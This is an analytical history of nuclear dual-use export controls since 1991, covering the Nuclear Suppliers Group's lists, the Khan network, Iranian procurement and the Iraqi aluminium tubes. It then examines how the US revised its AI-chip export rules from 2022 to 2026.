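Historians and officials usually credit Iraq with reviving the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Stewart calls the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme the primary driver of the group's 1991 meeting, and a speaker at a later seminar of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1999) said the case had shown "to all" the need for more effective controls. Thorne disagrees with part of this account. A 1978 law had required the United States to control dual-use nuclear goods, and American officials had been trying to persuade other suppliers to do the same ever since. They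 began serious talks about a common arrangement in mid-1990, and a delegation was touring Western Europe to discuss it in January 1991 when the start of the Gulf War cut the trip short.

On 21 February 1991, before the Gulf War had ended, Thorne chaired an informal meeting of 26 countries in The Hague and showed them working drafts of the guidelines and the list. UN inspectors did not begin work in Iraq until May, so the drafts cannot have been a response to their findings. Thorne had a personal interest in crediting the list to patient American diplomacy, but the order of events supports his account.

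He still credits the Gulf War with "giving the initiative the support needed to reach early agreement". Strulak similarly thinks a common view was forming by late 1990, but that the war showed suppliers how large the gap was and made closing it urgent. The inspections in Iraq may well have added to the pressure during the negotiations.

The 26 states met again in The Hague from 5 to 7 March 1991, at the invitation of the Netherlands. They kept this meeting informal too. According to Stewart, this was partly to placate Moscow, which wanted major customers such as India to take part. The Dutch called it a meeting of countries that adhered to the guidelines, to avoid suggesting a club. *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95*, an archive's summary of the British report, notes that participants acknowledged the lack of agreed controls on dual-use goods. They set up a working group under Thorne to write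 a list of these goods, and agreed to update their own trigger list to match the more detailed one the Zangger Committee had developed in the 1980s.

The working group held four week-long meetings over nine months and finished in January 1992. The full group's 27 members met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April and only had to adopt the result. The new arrangements took effect on 1 January 1993, according to Strulak, although each state still had to apply them through its own law. The United States already had a national list of such goods and was still amending it to match the common one in March 1994 (Federal Register, 1994).

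### The 1992 dual-use list

Thorne and Strulak both put the number of items on the new list at about 65. The contents pages of the original text, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), have 67 numbered lines, but two are only headings for the lines beneath them. The other 65 are entries, divided as follows.

| Category | Entries | Example |
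|---|---|---|
| Industrial equipment | 8 | Machines that form metal into cylinders |
| Materials | 16 | Maraging steel, a very strong alloy |
| Uranium isotope separation equipment | 14 | Frequency changers |
| Heavy water production equipment | 5 | Ammonia converters |
| Equipment for developing implosion systems | 5 | Flash X-ray equipment |
| Explosives and related equipment | 5 | Detonators |
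| Nuclear testing equipment | 3 | Oscilloscopes |
| Other | 9 | Tritium |

The list extended controls to the means of making trigger-list items, so that a government could block the export of a machine that shapes centrifuge rotors as well as the rotors themselves. It also added items used to design and test the bomb, which the NPT's export clause had never covered.

Most entries used performance thresholds to avoid restricting ordinary trade. The list covered maraging steel only above a specified strength, for example, and exempted pieces no larger than 75 millimetres in any dimension. Some entries also excluded specific innocent uses. One note exempted certain magnets exported as parts of medical scanners.

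Under the guidelines, suppliers were to refuse an export if the buyer would use it in a country without nuclear weapons for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear fuel work outside safeguards. They were also to refuse any export that carried "an unacceptable risk of diversion" to such work or conflicted with the aim of preventing proliferation.

To judge the risk, officials had to ask whether the buyer's country had joined the NPT or a similar treaty, whether it had any nuclear plants outside safeguards, and whether its government's conduct supported non-proliferation. They also had to ask whether the goods suited the stated use and whether that use suited the customer. An ordnance factory's order for high-frequency inverters, for example, might well have failed that last test. Other factors included any record of clandestine procurement and any earlier refusal of a licence.

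Before approving a sale, the supplier was to obtain a written statement of how and where the buyer would use the goods, and an assurance that neither the goods nor any copies would be used in a prohibited activity. For buyers in countries outside the arrangement, the supplier also had to secure a right to be asked before the goods were transferred to a third country. A determined buyer can still lie in these documents, but a false statement gives investigators something to check and the supplier grounds to refuse the next order.

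The test for dual-use goods left far more to judgement than the trigger list did. For trigger-list items, the new condition was that the buyer's country had full-scope safeguards. For dual-use goods, an official could refuse a sale even to a country that had joined every relevant treaty. After Iraq, that discretion was probably the most useful part of the arrangement, but it also meant that two governments could reach different decisions on the same order.

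Suppliers agreed in a memorandum of understanding to notify one another when they denied a licence, to try to stop a buyer refused in one country from placing the order in another whose officials knew nothing about the refusal. Members kept the notices confidential because publishing them would have warned the buyer to hide its purchases better. They soon complained that the notices arrived too slowly, and moved to a computerised system. The group could not veto a member's decision, so a supplier could still approve a sale that another had refused.

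At Warsaw the members also agreed to require full-scope safeguards for significant new exports of trigger-list items to countries without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety equipment and existing contracts. The agreement was possible because France, which joined the NPT in August 1992, had been ready to accept this condition by March 1991. Several other countries had already adopted such a policy on their own, beginning with Canada in 1976. The Warsaw agreement replaced these varying policies with a common standard.

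### Where the sixteen years went

Poor detection explains at most two or three of the sixteen years of delay. Britain suspected Pakistan's purpose in 1976 and controlled inverters in November 1978. Almost twelve years then passed before the United States began serious talks about a common list, and the talks and negotiations took less than two. The estimate attributes all the time between 1976 and November 1978 to uncertainty about what Pakistan was doing. This is generous, because Britain's stated reason for not acting in 1976 was that it lacked the legal power to intervene.

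The inverter controls are the best evidence that suppliers weren't waiting for technical knowledge. Britain's 1978 control covered outputs of 600 to 2,000 hertz, and the common list of 1992 used the same range. The 1992 list also set limits on power, distortion and frequency control, but engineers could presumably have settled those details in 1979.

This estimate covers only one item and one government. Britain knew more than Canada or Sweden, and suppliers could not learn from the evidence about inverters what else Pakistan and Iraq were buying. Because Britain could not share all its intelligence, other governments could honestly have doubts. But those doubts became harder to justify after several hundred démarches, and the Zangger Committee's experts were identifying other dual-use goods throughout the 1980s.

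France's refusal of full-scope safeguards is the most direct explanation for the years without meetings. Stewart argues that members chose to pause instead of moving on to problems they might have solved. But France was not solely responsible. French officials told Britain that they saw no need for another meeting but would not block one if there was a general wish for it. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted the group's work to continue, and the United States could have decided the matter.

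President Carter's administration, which took office in 1977, cared most about reprocessing. It set up an international study of nuclear fuel cycles and preferred to wait for its findings. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later told Stewart that this shelved the question of full-scope safeguards. The focus on reprocessing made sense when Pakistan was buying a reprocessing plant from France, but it made less sense after France cancelled the sale and Pakistan turned to centrifuges. The administration also had reasons to be gentle with Pakistan, which it feared might become "disintegrating or radicalized".

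Strulak says that some suppliers did not want to go beyond the conditions of 1977 for commercial reasons. His example is full-scope safeguards, which would have lost them nuclear sales. For dual-use goods, the evidence of a commercial motive comes from other sources. West Germany was reluctant to jeopardise export business, and the British Department of Trade had misgivings. Commercial interest slowed suppliers down but did not always decide the outcome. Britain overrode the department's misgivings, and seven countries besides Canada adopted full-scope safeguards by 1990 without waiting for their competitors.

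Developing countries regarded the London Club as a cartel and accused it of discrimination, which gave all the suppliers a respectable reason not to meet. France cited these countries' likely reaction when it argued against further meetings, and Thorne agrees that fear of such criticism was one reason the group didn't meet. It is hard to tell how much of this concern was sincere, since a government that wanted to avoid a meeting for commercial reasons would have said the same thing.

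Thorne doubts that the missing meetings mattered much. He argues that consensus on a major improvement such as full-scope safeguards was unlikely before 1990, so an active group would only have entrenched its earlier shortcomings. Stewart thinks that a group that kept meeting would probably have coordinated controls on the goods Pakistan and Iraq wanted, even without agreement on safeguards. Stewart's argument is stronger for dual-use goods, because the 1992 dual-use guidelines did not make full-scope safeguards an absolute condition of sale. Suppliers could have separated dual-use controls from the safeguards question years earlier. A meeting in 1979 would probably have produced a much shorter list than the 1992 one, perhaps little more than the inverters and a few other items Pakistan was known to be seeking, and West Germany might have resisted even that.

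## Whether the wider nuclear lists worked

The 1992 dual-use list let officials stop sales that the trigger list did not cover. But officials can still approve a sale that turns out to be dangerous, and a buyer who is refused can find another supplier who doesn't apply for a licence.

### Licensed sales to countries of concern

The United States had its own list of nuclear-related dual-use goods long before the common list took effect in 1993, so its records show how officials used one. The Commerce Department granted about 336,000 licences in the fiscal years 1985 to 1992, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO). Of these, 54,862, for goods worth $29.3 billion, were for 36 countries that the government had identified as a possible proliferation concern. Commerce approved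 87% of the applications for these countries, compared with 89.1% worldwide, so the government's concern about a country made little difference to the approval rate. It denied 1.2% of the applications for the 36 countries and returned most of the others without a decision, for example because the exporter had supplied too little information.

This was less of a problem than it looks. A licence requirement is meant to let officials examine a sale, and 86% of the licences for the 36 countries were for computers and related equipment. For other goods, the numbers varied greatly with how many ordinary uses the item had.

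| Item on the American list | Licences approved for the 36 countries, 1985–1992 |
|---|---|
| Measuring, calibrating and testing equipment | 2,480 |
| Oscilloscopes | 1,101 |
| Lasers | 958 |
| Numerical control equipment | 453 |
| Beryllium | 9 |
| Spin-forming and flow-forming machines | 2 |
| Maraging steel | 1 |
| Aluminium or titanium tubing | 0 |
| Centrifuge rotor assemblies | 0 |
| Phosphor-bronze mesh | 0 |

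The numbers at the bottom of the table are low because hardly anyone applied, not because applications were refused. Energy Department officials told GAO that illegitimate buyers knew they would be turned down for these goods and so didn't ask. That may be the closest thing to a record of deterrence that a licensing office can produce, but the American files would look the same whether those buyers gave up or went to a supplier in another country.

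GAO then looked more closely at Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Between 1988 and 1992, Commerce approved 24,048 licences for these eight countries, and 1,508 of them were for organisations involved or suspected of involvement in developing nuclear weapons or making the material for them. Israel accounted for 880. GAO had no evidence that any of these exports had helped a weapons programme. This is weak reassurance, because American officials did not systematically verify foreign governments' assurances, and about 63% of their pre-licence checks on buyers in the eight countries concerned goods that experts at the nuclear weapons laboratories considered less worrying.

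In late 1989 officials approved the sale of two grinding machines, worth $1.5 million, to a Pakistani military organisation. The machines could make critical parts of a nuclear weapon. Officials had first refused the licence, and had recommended refusing the same buyer less than $2,000 worth of Kevlar fabric. They approved the machines after the exporter argued that diversion was unlikely. The exporter was supposed to send regular reports on the machines, but Commerce officials said it never sent any.

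In Iraq the problem was that US officials knew too little about the nuclear programme and its buyers. The United States approved 23 licences to export computer equipment to organisations that the United Nations later connected to the nuclear weapons programme. At the time, officials had identified only one of these buyers, the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, as sensitive, and did not know that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium. A government assessment concluded that Iraq might have used such computers to design weapons and run machine tools.

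A longer list would not have helped in either case, since the machines and many of the computers were already on it.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan equipped Pakistan's enrichment programme, then sold what he had learned to other countries. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he had come home from Europe with a list of 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The institute quotes him as saying that his knowledge of these manufacturers was "an asset" and that he had working prototypes within two years.

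By the time governments exposed Khan's network in 2003 and 2004, it had spent more than a decade supplying Iran, North Korea and Libya. According to *Transfer controls*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, several of Khan's collaborators worked from countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The common dual-use list was in force in those countries for most of this period.

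The discovery that did most to break up the network came in October 2003, when German and Italian authorities diverted a ship called the *BBC China* to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A company in Malaysia had made the parts and said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Such parts are central to enrichment, and suppliers had listed them since the 1980s. But Malaysia was not a member of the suppliers' group and had no export control law, and adding more dual-use items to the lists would not have changed that.

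The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, published a summary of a 2010 discussion with the verdict that "export controls failed". This is fair for Iran and North Korea, which both went on to build enrichment plants. It is less obvious for Libya, which had to rely on a smuggling ring for parts, never got a working enrichment plant and gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after the seizure. If Libya had been able to order the same equipment openly, there would have been no secret shipment to intercept, but it might have had a plant.

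### Rules about buyers and uses

Governments responded to the Khan network mainly by trying to cover more countries and more kinds of transaction. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have laws against helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to keep effective controls on exports, transit and brokering. The resolution applied to Malaysia as well as Germany, but it has no common control list, and each state decides what counts as effective.

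An obligation of this kind is worth little if a government lacks the officials or the interest to carry it out. The separate UN sanctions on Iran provide some evidence of this. In January 2011, 75% of states had not submitted the reports they owed on how they were applying the latest sanctions resolution, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report* (2011). The panel, eight specialists who investigated violations for the Security Council, thought some states found the paperwork burdensome and others considered Iran too far away to matter.

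The suppliers' group itself turned to catch-all controls in 2004. President George W. Bush called on the group to do more in a speech on 11 February, as his under-secretary John Bolton reminded members in *Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary* (2004). In March a preparatory meeting agreed to a European Union proposal for catch-all language in the dual-use guidelines, according to the US government information service USINFO (2004), and the full group adopted it in Sweden in May. Members should now require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use it for a "nuclear explosive activity". The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Are there provisions to control items that are not listed* explains that members apply this through their own licensing systems and are "encouraged" to tell one another about refusals.

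This was arguably a bigger change than any new entry, because it covered all goods. But a supplier might struggle to apply the phrase "nuclear explosive activity" to goods for an enrichment plant that the buyer described as civilian, as Iran described its own. The Security Council dealt with this in the Iran sanctions by banning everything on the suppliers' lists, plus any other item that a state decided could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water work.

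Members also kept revising the lists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, records that in 2006 they added valves especially designed or prepared for enrichment plants. In 2013 they adopted 28 amendments at a single meeting and asked the IAEA to publish a total of 54. The 2011 revision set conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology instead of lengthening the lists. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) welcomed the conditions because they limited such sales to countries that complied with their non-proliferation obligations and met agreed safeguards and safety standards. Members had argued about the conditions for years. Turkey objected that they would restrict access to nuclear technology more than the NPT did, and Brazil and Argentina opposed making stricter IAEA inspections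 a condition of supply.

### What Iran and North Korea bought

If the wider lists affected Iran, its buyers would probably have avoided listed goods or disguised them better. Investigators found a good deal of both. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014) covers 30 cases, most of them reportedly related to Iran's nuclear programme. The goods were on the lists in only three cases. In the others, the goods fell below the control thresholds, and governments stopped them under catch-all rules about the end use or end user. They acted on intelligence each time, and all but one of the interceptions took place in third countries.

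The share of listed goods in all of Iran's purchases could be quite different from three in thirty, because these were only the cases that governments detected and chose to report. Even so, without catch-all rules, officials would have had to let most of these shipments go.

An earlier case shows how small the difference between a listed and an unlisted good can be. In December 2010, South Korean authorities held three crates of phosphor-bronze wire mesh at Seoul's airport, on the way from China to Turkey. The mesh was probably for distilling heavy water. The suppliers' list covers such mesh only if it has been treated so that water spreads easily over its surface, and this batch was untreated. The shipment was traced to an Iranian chemical company. The panel concluded that the mesh could contribute to heavy water production after further work. The American files for 1985 to 1992 contain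 no licence for the listed kind of mesh for any country, so a buyer who wanted it for a secret plant had good reason to order untreated mesh instead.

Valves pose a similar problem on a larger scale. The dual-use list covers bellows-sealed valves of at least a certain size made of aluminium or nickel alloys. Experts told the panel that these are a small fraction of the valves an industrial nuclear plant needs. Many of the others resemble petrochemical valves, which Iran also buys in large quantities. Suppliers could lower the size threshold, but they would then have to license a large part of the trade in industrial valves.

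Some of the failures were unrelated to thresholds. Spain refused licences for spark-erosion machine tools bound for a turbine-blade maker in Tehran through an alleged front company in Turkey, but seven of the machines still left Spain in April 2010.

In 2011 the panel judged that sanctions were constraining Iran's purchases "and thus slowing development" of its nuclear and missile programmes. In the same report, it acknowledged that the effect of the UN measures was difficult to assess, particularly alongside the harsher sanctions some governments had imposed on their own. By 2014 the panel found that authorities had increasing difficulty connecting goods below the thresholds with forbidden users in Iran, perhaps because the buyers had become more sophisticated.

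The Security Council lifted these sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The resolutions came back into force in 2025, after foreign ministers complained that Iran was not keeping to the deal (Council of the EU, 2025). Officials are therefore applying some of the same rules again.

The evidence on North Korea is thinner, and much of it concerns missiles. After South Korea recovered debris from a rocket that the North had launched in December 2012, the UN panel on North Korea traced foreign commercial components in it and concluded that the country could assemble complex systems from parts bought around the world. The most important nuclear discovery came from a visit rather than from intercepted goods. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed an American group a hall that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges, and the scientists in the group were astonished at its size. The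 controls may have slowed the plant, but they had not given outsiders a good idea of how far it had progressed.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Intelligence agencies can detect an attempted purchase and still misjudge its purpose. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy, and authorities in Jordan seized a shipment that summer. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, but centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. A joint intelligence assessment in October 2002 adopted the CIA's view over the objections of the Energy and State Departments, and the Bush administration used the tubes in its public case for war.

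The aluminum tubes Iraq tried to buy were for rockets. The IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of any other purpose, and the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion reached much the same conclusion in 2004.

The tubes' dimensions had suggested from the start that they were for rockets. They were 81 millimetres across with walls 3.3 millimetres thick, which matched a rocket that Iraq already made. Centrifuge rotor walls are normally much thinner. Those in Iran's basic centrifuge are about 1 millimetre thick, according to the UN Panel of Experts. The CIA's analysts pointed out in response that Iraq was demanding unusually tight tolerances, paying a high price and trying to hide the purchase.

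Iraq's secrecy should have counted for very little as evidence that the aluminium tubes had a nuclear purpose. Tubes of that strength and diameter were on the suppliers' dual-use list, and UN resolutions forbade Iraq to import them for any purpose, so it had to hide the order even if it wanted them only for rockets. Concealment is good evidence of a forbidden purpose when the buyer could have bought the goods openly for an innocent one. The more goods a control list or an embargo covers, the less an analyst can learn from a buyer's lies. This drawback of widening is separate from lost trade, and it was serious in this case.

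Investigators had better evidence about another set of tubes. In April 2003 German authorities had a ship stopped that was carrying 214 aluminium tubes, which a German company had sold supposedly for use by an aircraft manufacturer in China. Their dimensions matched the outer casing of a centrifuge made by Urenco, whose designs Khan had stolen. Investigators concluded that the real customer was North Korea, and the hall of centrifuges seven years later supported that conclusion. Both sets of tubes were aluminium and somebody had hidden the purpose of both, but the measurements of the second set more clearly fitted one use and no other.

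### Could a determined state do without imports?

GAO lists the aims of the American controls as signalling opposition to proliferation, raising its cost and gaining time for diplomacy. By that standard, controls that delay a country's bomb by ten years have partly succeeded, and their defenders do not need to show that they stopped any country from getting one.

There is decent evidence that foreign goods mattered to the programmes that governments worried about most. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a collection of case studies, finds that enriching uranium has generally taken more foreign help than separating plutonium, and that the amount of help depended on the country's skill at procurement and the effectiveness of suppliers' controls. For example, experts consulted by the UN panel believed that Iran made its centrifuge rotors and bellows itself, but from imported aluminium alloy, carbon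 fibre and maraging steel. The UN Panel of Experts (2012) had already named high-grade carbon fibre as a critical item for Iran's more advanced centrifuges. In December 2012 one government seized 7,200 kilograms of carbon fibre, above the control threshold, on its way to Iran.

Another test is whether nuclear programmes took longer after suppliers widened their lists. Stewart argues that the suppliers' group only became a functional regime in the 1990s. If he is right, and if functional controls cause delay, later programmes should have taken longer. Pakistan was enriching uranium within a decade of Khan's return, while Iran got its first centrifuge drawings from Khan's associates in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. The comparison favours the controls, but less strongly than the dates alone would, because Iran was at war until 1988, suspended enrichment for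 part of the period from 2003 and may have been in less of a hurry.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the State Department, thinks the whole approach is out of date. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could control, because manufacturing tools have improved everywhere and the machine has hardly changed. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources", a level of resources he thinks many or most developing countries could now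 match.

On this view, a longer list is worse than useless if it persuades governments that they have dealt with the problem. Kemp also points out that a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. If a state makes everything at home, investigators have no orders to trace and no ships to stop. He would put the effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons, such as threats to their security and the prestige of having a bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American specialists have been divided since 1945 over whether to limit supply or reduce demand, and doubts that one article will end the disagreement.

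Kemp makes a strong case that most states could build centrifuges, but a weaker one that controls made no difference to those that tried. Iran spent years setting up front companies and risking seizures to import metal and carbon fibre, which would be odd if it could have done without them. Kemp could reply that imports were merely cheaper or better, and for a basic machine that may be true, but controls are supposed to remove exactly that advantage. An advanced rotor lets a plant produce more with fewer machines, so denying the carbon fibre for it could delay a programme even if a basic rotor was always available. The length of the delay depends on whether the state is willing to build a larger plant with worse centrifuges, which is easier for a state that needs only a few bombs.

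Kemp concedes something similar in an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*. He says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because of their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. So controls probably work best against badly organised buyers. They can't design around a missing part as a well-run programme can, so they have to buy the finished product from somebody like Khan, who charges a great deal and may be watched by intelligence agencies.

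None of this gives a figure for the delay, because nobody can count purchases that buyers never attempted. Counting detected cases doesn't solve the problem, because the count can fall for several reasons. Several governments told the UN panel that they had seen fewer Iranian attempts to buy forbidden goods since mid-2013, and the Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* describes a further fall reported by a later panel. Iran may have been buying less because it was negotiating a nuclear deal at the time, and governments may have been slow to report cases. Better concealment would also have lowered the numbers, as would controls that had finally convinced the buyers to stop.

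A more promising test is to follow one good and see whether buyers changed what they ordered after suppliers listed it. The closest case is a shipment of several hundred inverters that one government intercepted on its way to Iran in November 2012. Iran had previously bought inverters that ran at about 1,000 hertz, the frequency its centrifuges need. The intercepted inverters ran at up to 400 hertz, below the 600-hertz threshold that suppliers adopted in 1992. Experts told the panel that upgrading some of them would not be technically difficult, but the manufacturer said it was impossible. If the experts were right and the inverters were for centrifuges, the listing had forced Iran to buy an inferior product and modify it, a real but hardly decisive obstacle. The panel could not establish whether the inverters were for centrifuges, because the shipping documents named only an individual in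 Iran and gave no end use.

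## How US chip controls were revised from 2022 to 2026

The first US thresholds for AI chips had the same weakness as the 600-hertz limit on inverters, because a manufacturer could sell a product that fell just below them. BIS revised its rule within about a year, much faster than nuclear suppliers had revised theirs, partly because it did not need other governments' consent. It made further large changes in December 2024, January 2025 and November 2026, and loosened some controls in between. Covert procurement prompted only some of these changes.

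### October 2022: two thresholds at once

BIS's rule of 7 October 2022 had two parts, one on advanced chips and supercomputers and the other on chipmaking. BIS based the rule on assessments of how the chips could help China's military, not on a smuggling case. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the aim was to keep high-end chips from the entire Chinese AI industry. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give its armed forces the best commercial AI technology, so a rule that named only military customers would have missed most of the relevant companies.

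A chip needed a licence only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rule by lowering either figure, and Nvidia slowed the link to make the A800 and H800.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS relied too heavily on the speed of the link between chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the customer could adjust after the sale. BIS also underestimated how much computing power a company could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works.

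Most of the controls were in force by 21 October, two weeks after the announcement. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) told exporters that further significant changes were "virtually guaranteed".

### October 2023: performance density and more countries

A year later, BIS had to deal with other workarounds besides redesigned chips. It had seen Chinese organisations use third countries to divert or access restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the Chinese AI company SenseTime was accused of using intermediaries to buy banned components, and another, iFlyTek, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

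These cases showed different gaps in the controls. The A800 and H800 were lawful products, and they showed that the threshold was badly chosen. Buying through intermediaries in third countries was covert procurement, or close to it, and showed that the rule covered too few destinations. iFlyTek relied on remote access.

BIS dropped link speed from the threshold and used performance density instead, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

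The density test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6. Half of that chip would have a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres, so its density would still be 6 and it would still need a licence.

Some weaker chips fell into what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "grey zone". Exporters had to notify BIS before selling them. This was a sensible answer to lawful redesign, since officials could see a new product before it reached China in quantity.

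The new test still did not measure memory speed, so Nvidia could design the H20 with fast memory and stay under the limits.

To deal with diversion, BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), by applying it to the existing country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. None of these groups included Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, so exporters could still ship advanced chips there without a licence unless the buyer was Chinese-owned or the exporter knew of a restricted use.

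The same rule closed part of the ownership gap by introducing the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It did not expressly mention rented computing, although iFlyTek's arrangement was already public.

Nvidia sold its redesigned chips openly for most of the year between the two rules, so detection caused little of the delay. US officials spent most of that year deciding what to do and writing the second rule.

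### December 2024: memory and chipmaking tools

In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. A smaller number generally means a more advanced process, and the American controls were supposed to hold Chinese chipmakers at about 14 to 16 nanometres. CSIS calls the phone the most dramatic demonstration that officials had underestimated China's ability to work around technical thresholds.

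The phone showed that SMIC had the tools to make such a processor, but not how it had got them. SMIC could have lawfully bought older lithography machines, which a chipmaker can use to reach 7 nanometres by printing each layer in several passes. The case is therefore evidence of a gap in the controls on tools, but weak evidence of covert procurement.

BIS tightened the controls on tools the next month, in its October 2023 package. The larger response came on 2 December 2024, fifteen months after the phone appeared. BIS said this package was meant to impair the ability of certain countries and companies to make advanced chips. It covered more types of chipmaking tools and related software, high-bandwidth memory, and the software keys that unlock design and production programs.

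The control on high-bandwidth memory filled an obvious gap. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that US rules on AI hardware had until then concentrated on processors. A Chinese company that designed its own AI processor and had it made in China could still import the memory for it. BIS could have seen this gap without a smuggling case, because every leading AI chip used such memory, but the control came almost 26 months after the first chip rule.

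BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even one chip of American origin, and told exporters to presume that every foreign-made chipmaking tool contains one. A tool made in South Korea from mostly Korean parts could now need an American licence. The extended rule covered sales of a specified set of tools to China generally, and sales of nearly all other chipmaking tools to particular factories that BIS had marked on the Entity List.

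BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, they were in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and BIS listed them to address the risk of diversion. The package therefore responded to suspected diversion and also restricted goods that buyers had been free to import.

### January 2025: a Taiwanese chip in a Huawei processor

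A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. The largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes Nvidia's chips. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, found a piece of silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor.

TSMC could not lawfully have made the part in Huawei's processor for Huawei. BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and since 2020 the foreign direct product rule had barred foundries from using American tools to make advanced chips for the company. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

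If another company had ordered the chips on Huawei's behalf, the gap was in enforcement, because the rules already covered the product, the destination and the real customer. Enforcement was difficult because the design and customer name that a foundry sees may not reveal who will end up with the chips or even what they are for.

In November 2024, BIS reportedly addressed the immediate risk by sending TSMC an is-informed letter that stopped shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. On 16 January 2025, less than three months after the discovery became public, BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It added Sophgo to the Entity List the same month.

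Under this "foundry rule", foundries and the companies that package and test their chips must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. According to BIS (2026), the original rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption, which involved designers that BIS had approved, packaging companies that it had approved, and other designers that met its criteria for being "authorized". Packaging companies matter because they can see the finished product, and can count its transistors or notice that it includes high-bandwidth memory.

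Before January 2025, a designer could lie to the foundry about a chip, and the foundry had no general duty to disprove the claim. After that, the presumption meant that the foundry needed a reason to treat the chip as harmless. Even honest designers of phone or car processors therefore had to show that their chips were harmless, or find a manufacturer that could vouch for them.

In April 2026 BIS postponed a deadline in the rule from 13 April to 31 December. In August, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, wrote to BIS asking it to clarify that the rule was still in effect.

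### Looser controls from May 2025

Doubts about what was still in force stemmed from another January 2025 rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. Eighteen close allies would have had easy access, and most other countries would have had limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also contained the control on model weights. Its worldwide coverage would have closed the destination gap before regulators knew which country smugglers would use next.

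Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster attributed the decision to the change of administration and to protests from industry and allied governments. BIS did not claim that diversion had stopped, and the rule's opponents did not need to show that it had.

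The older controls stayed in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a policy statement that BIS issued when it rescinded the rule. In it, BIS warned suppliers that a data centre training AI models for companies headquartered in China was a red flag, because the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning concerned particular uses, so a data centre that rented chips to an ordinary Chinese internet company could reasonably think this was not forbidden.

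BIS's May 2025 announcement also seems to have left some exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS issued guidance a year later, on 31 May 2026, confirming that they did. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains that the licence requirement dated from November 2023 and that the May 2025 decision had not changed it. The guidance therefore added no new duty and restated a rule that already covered the ownership gap.

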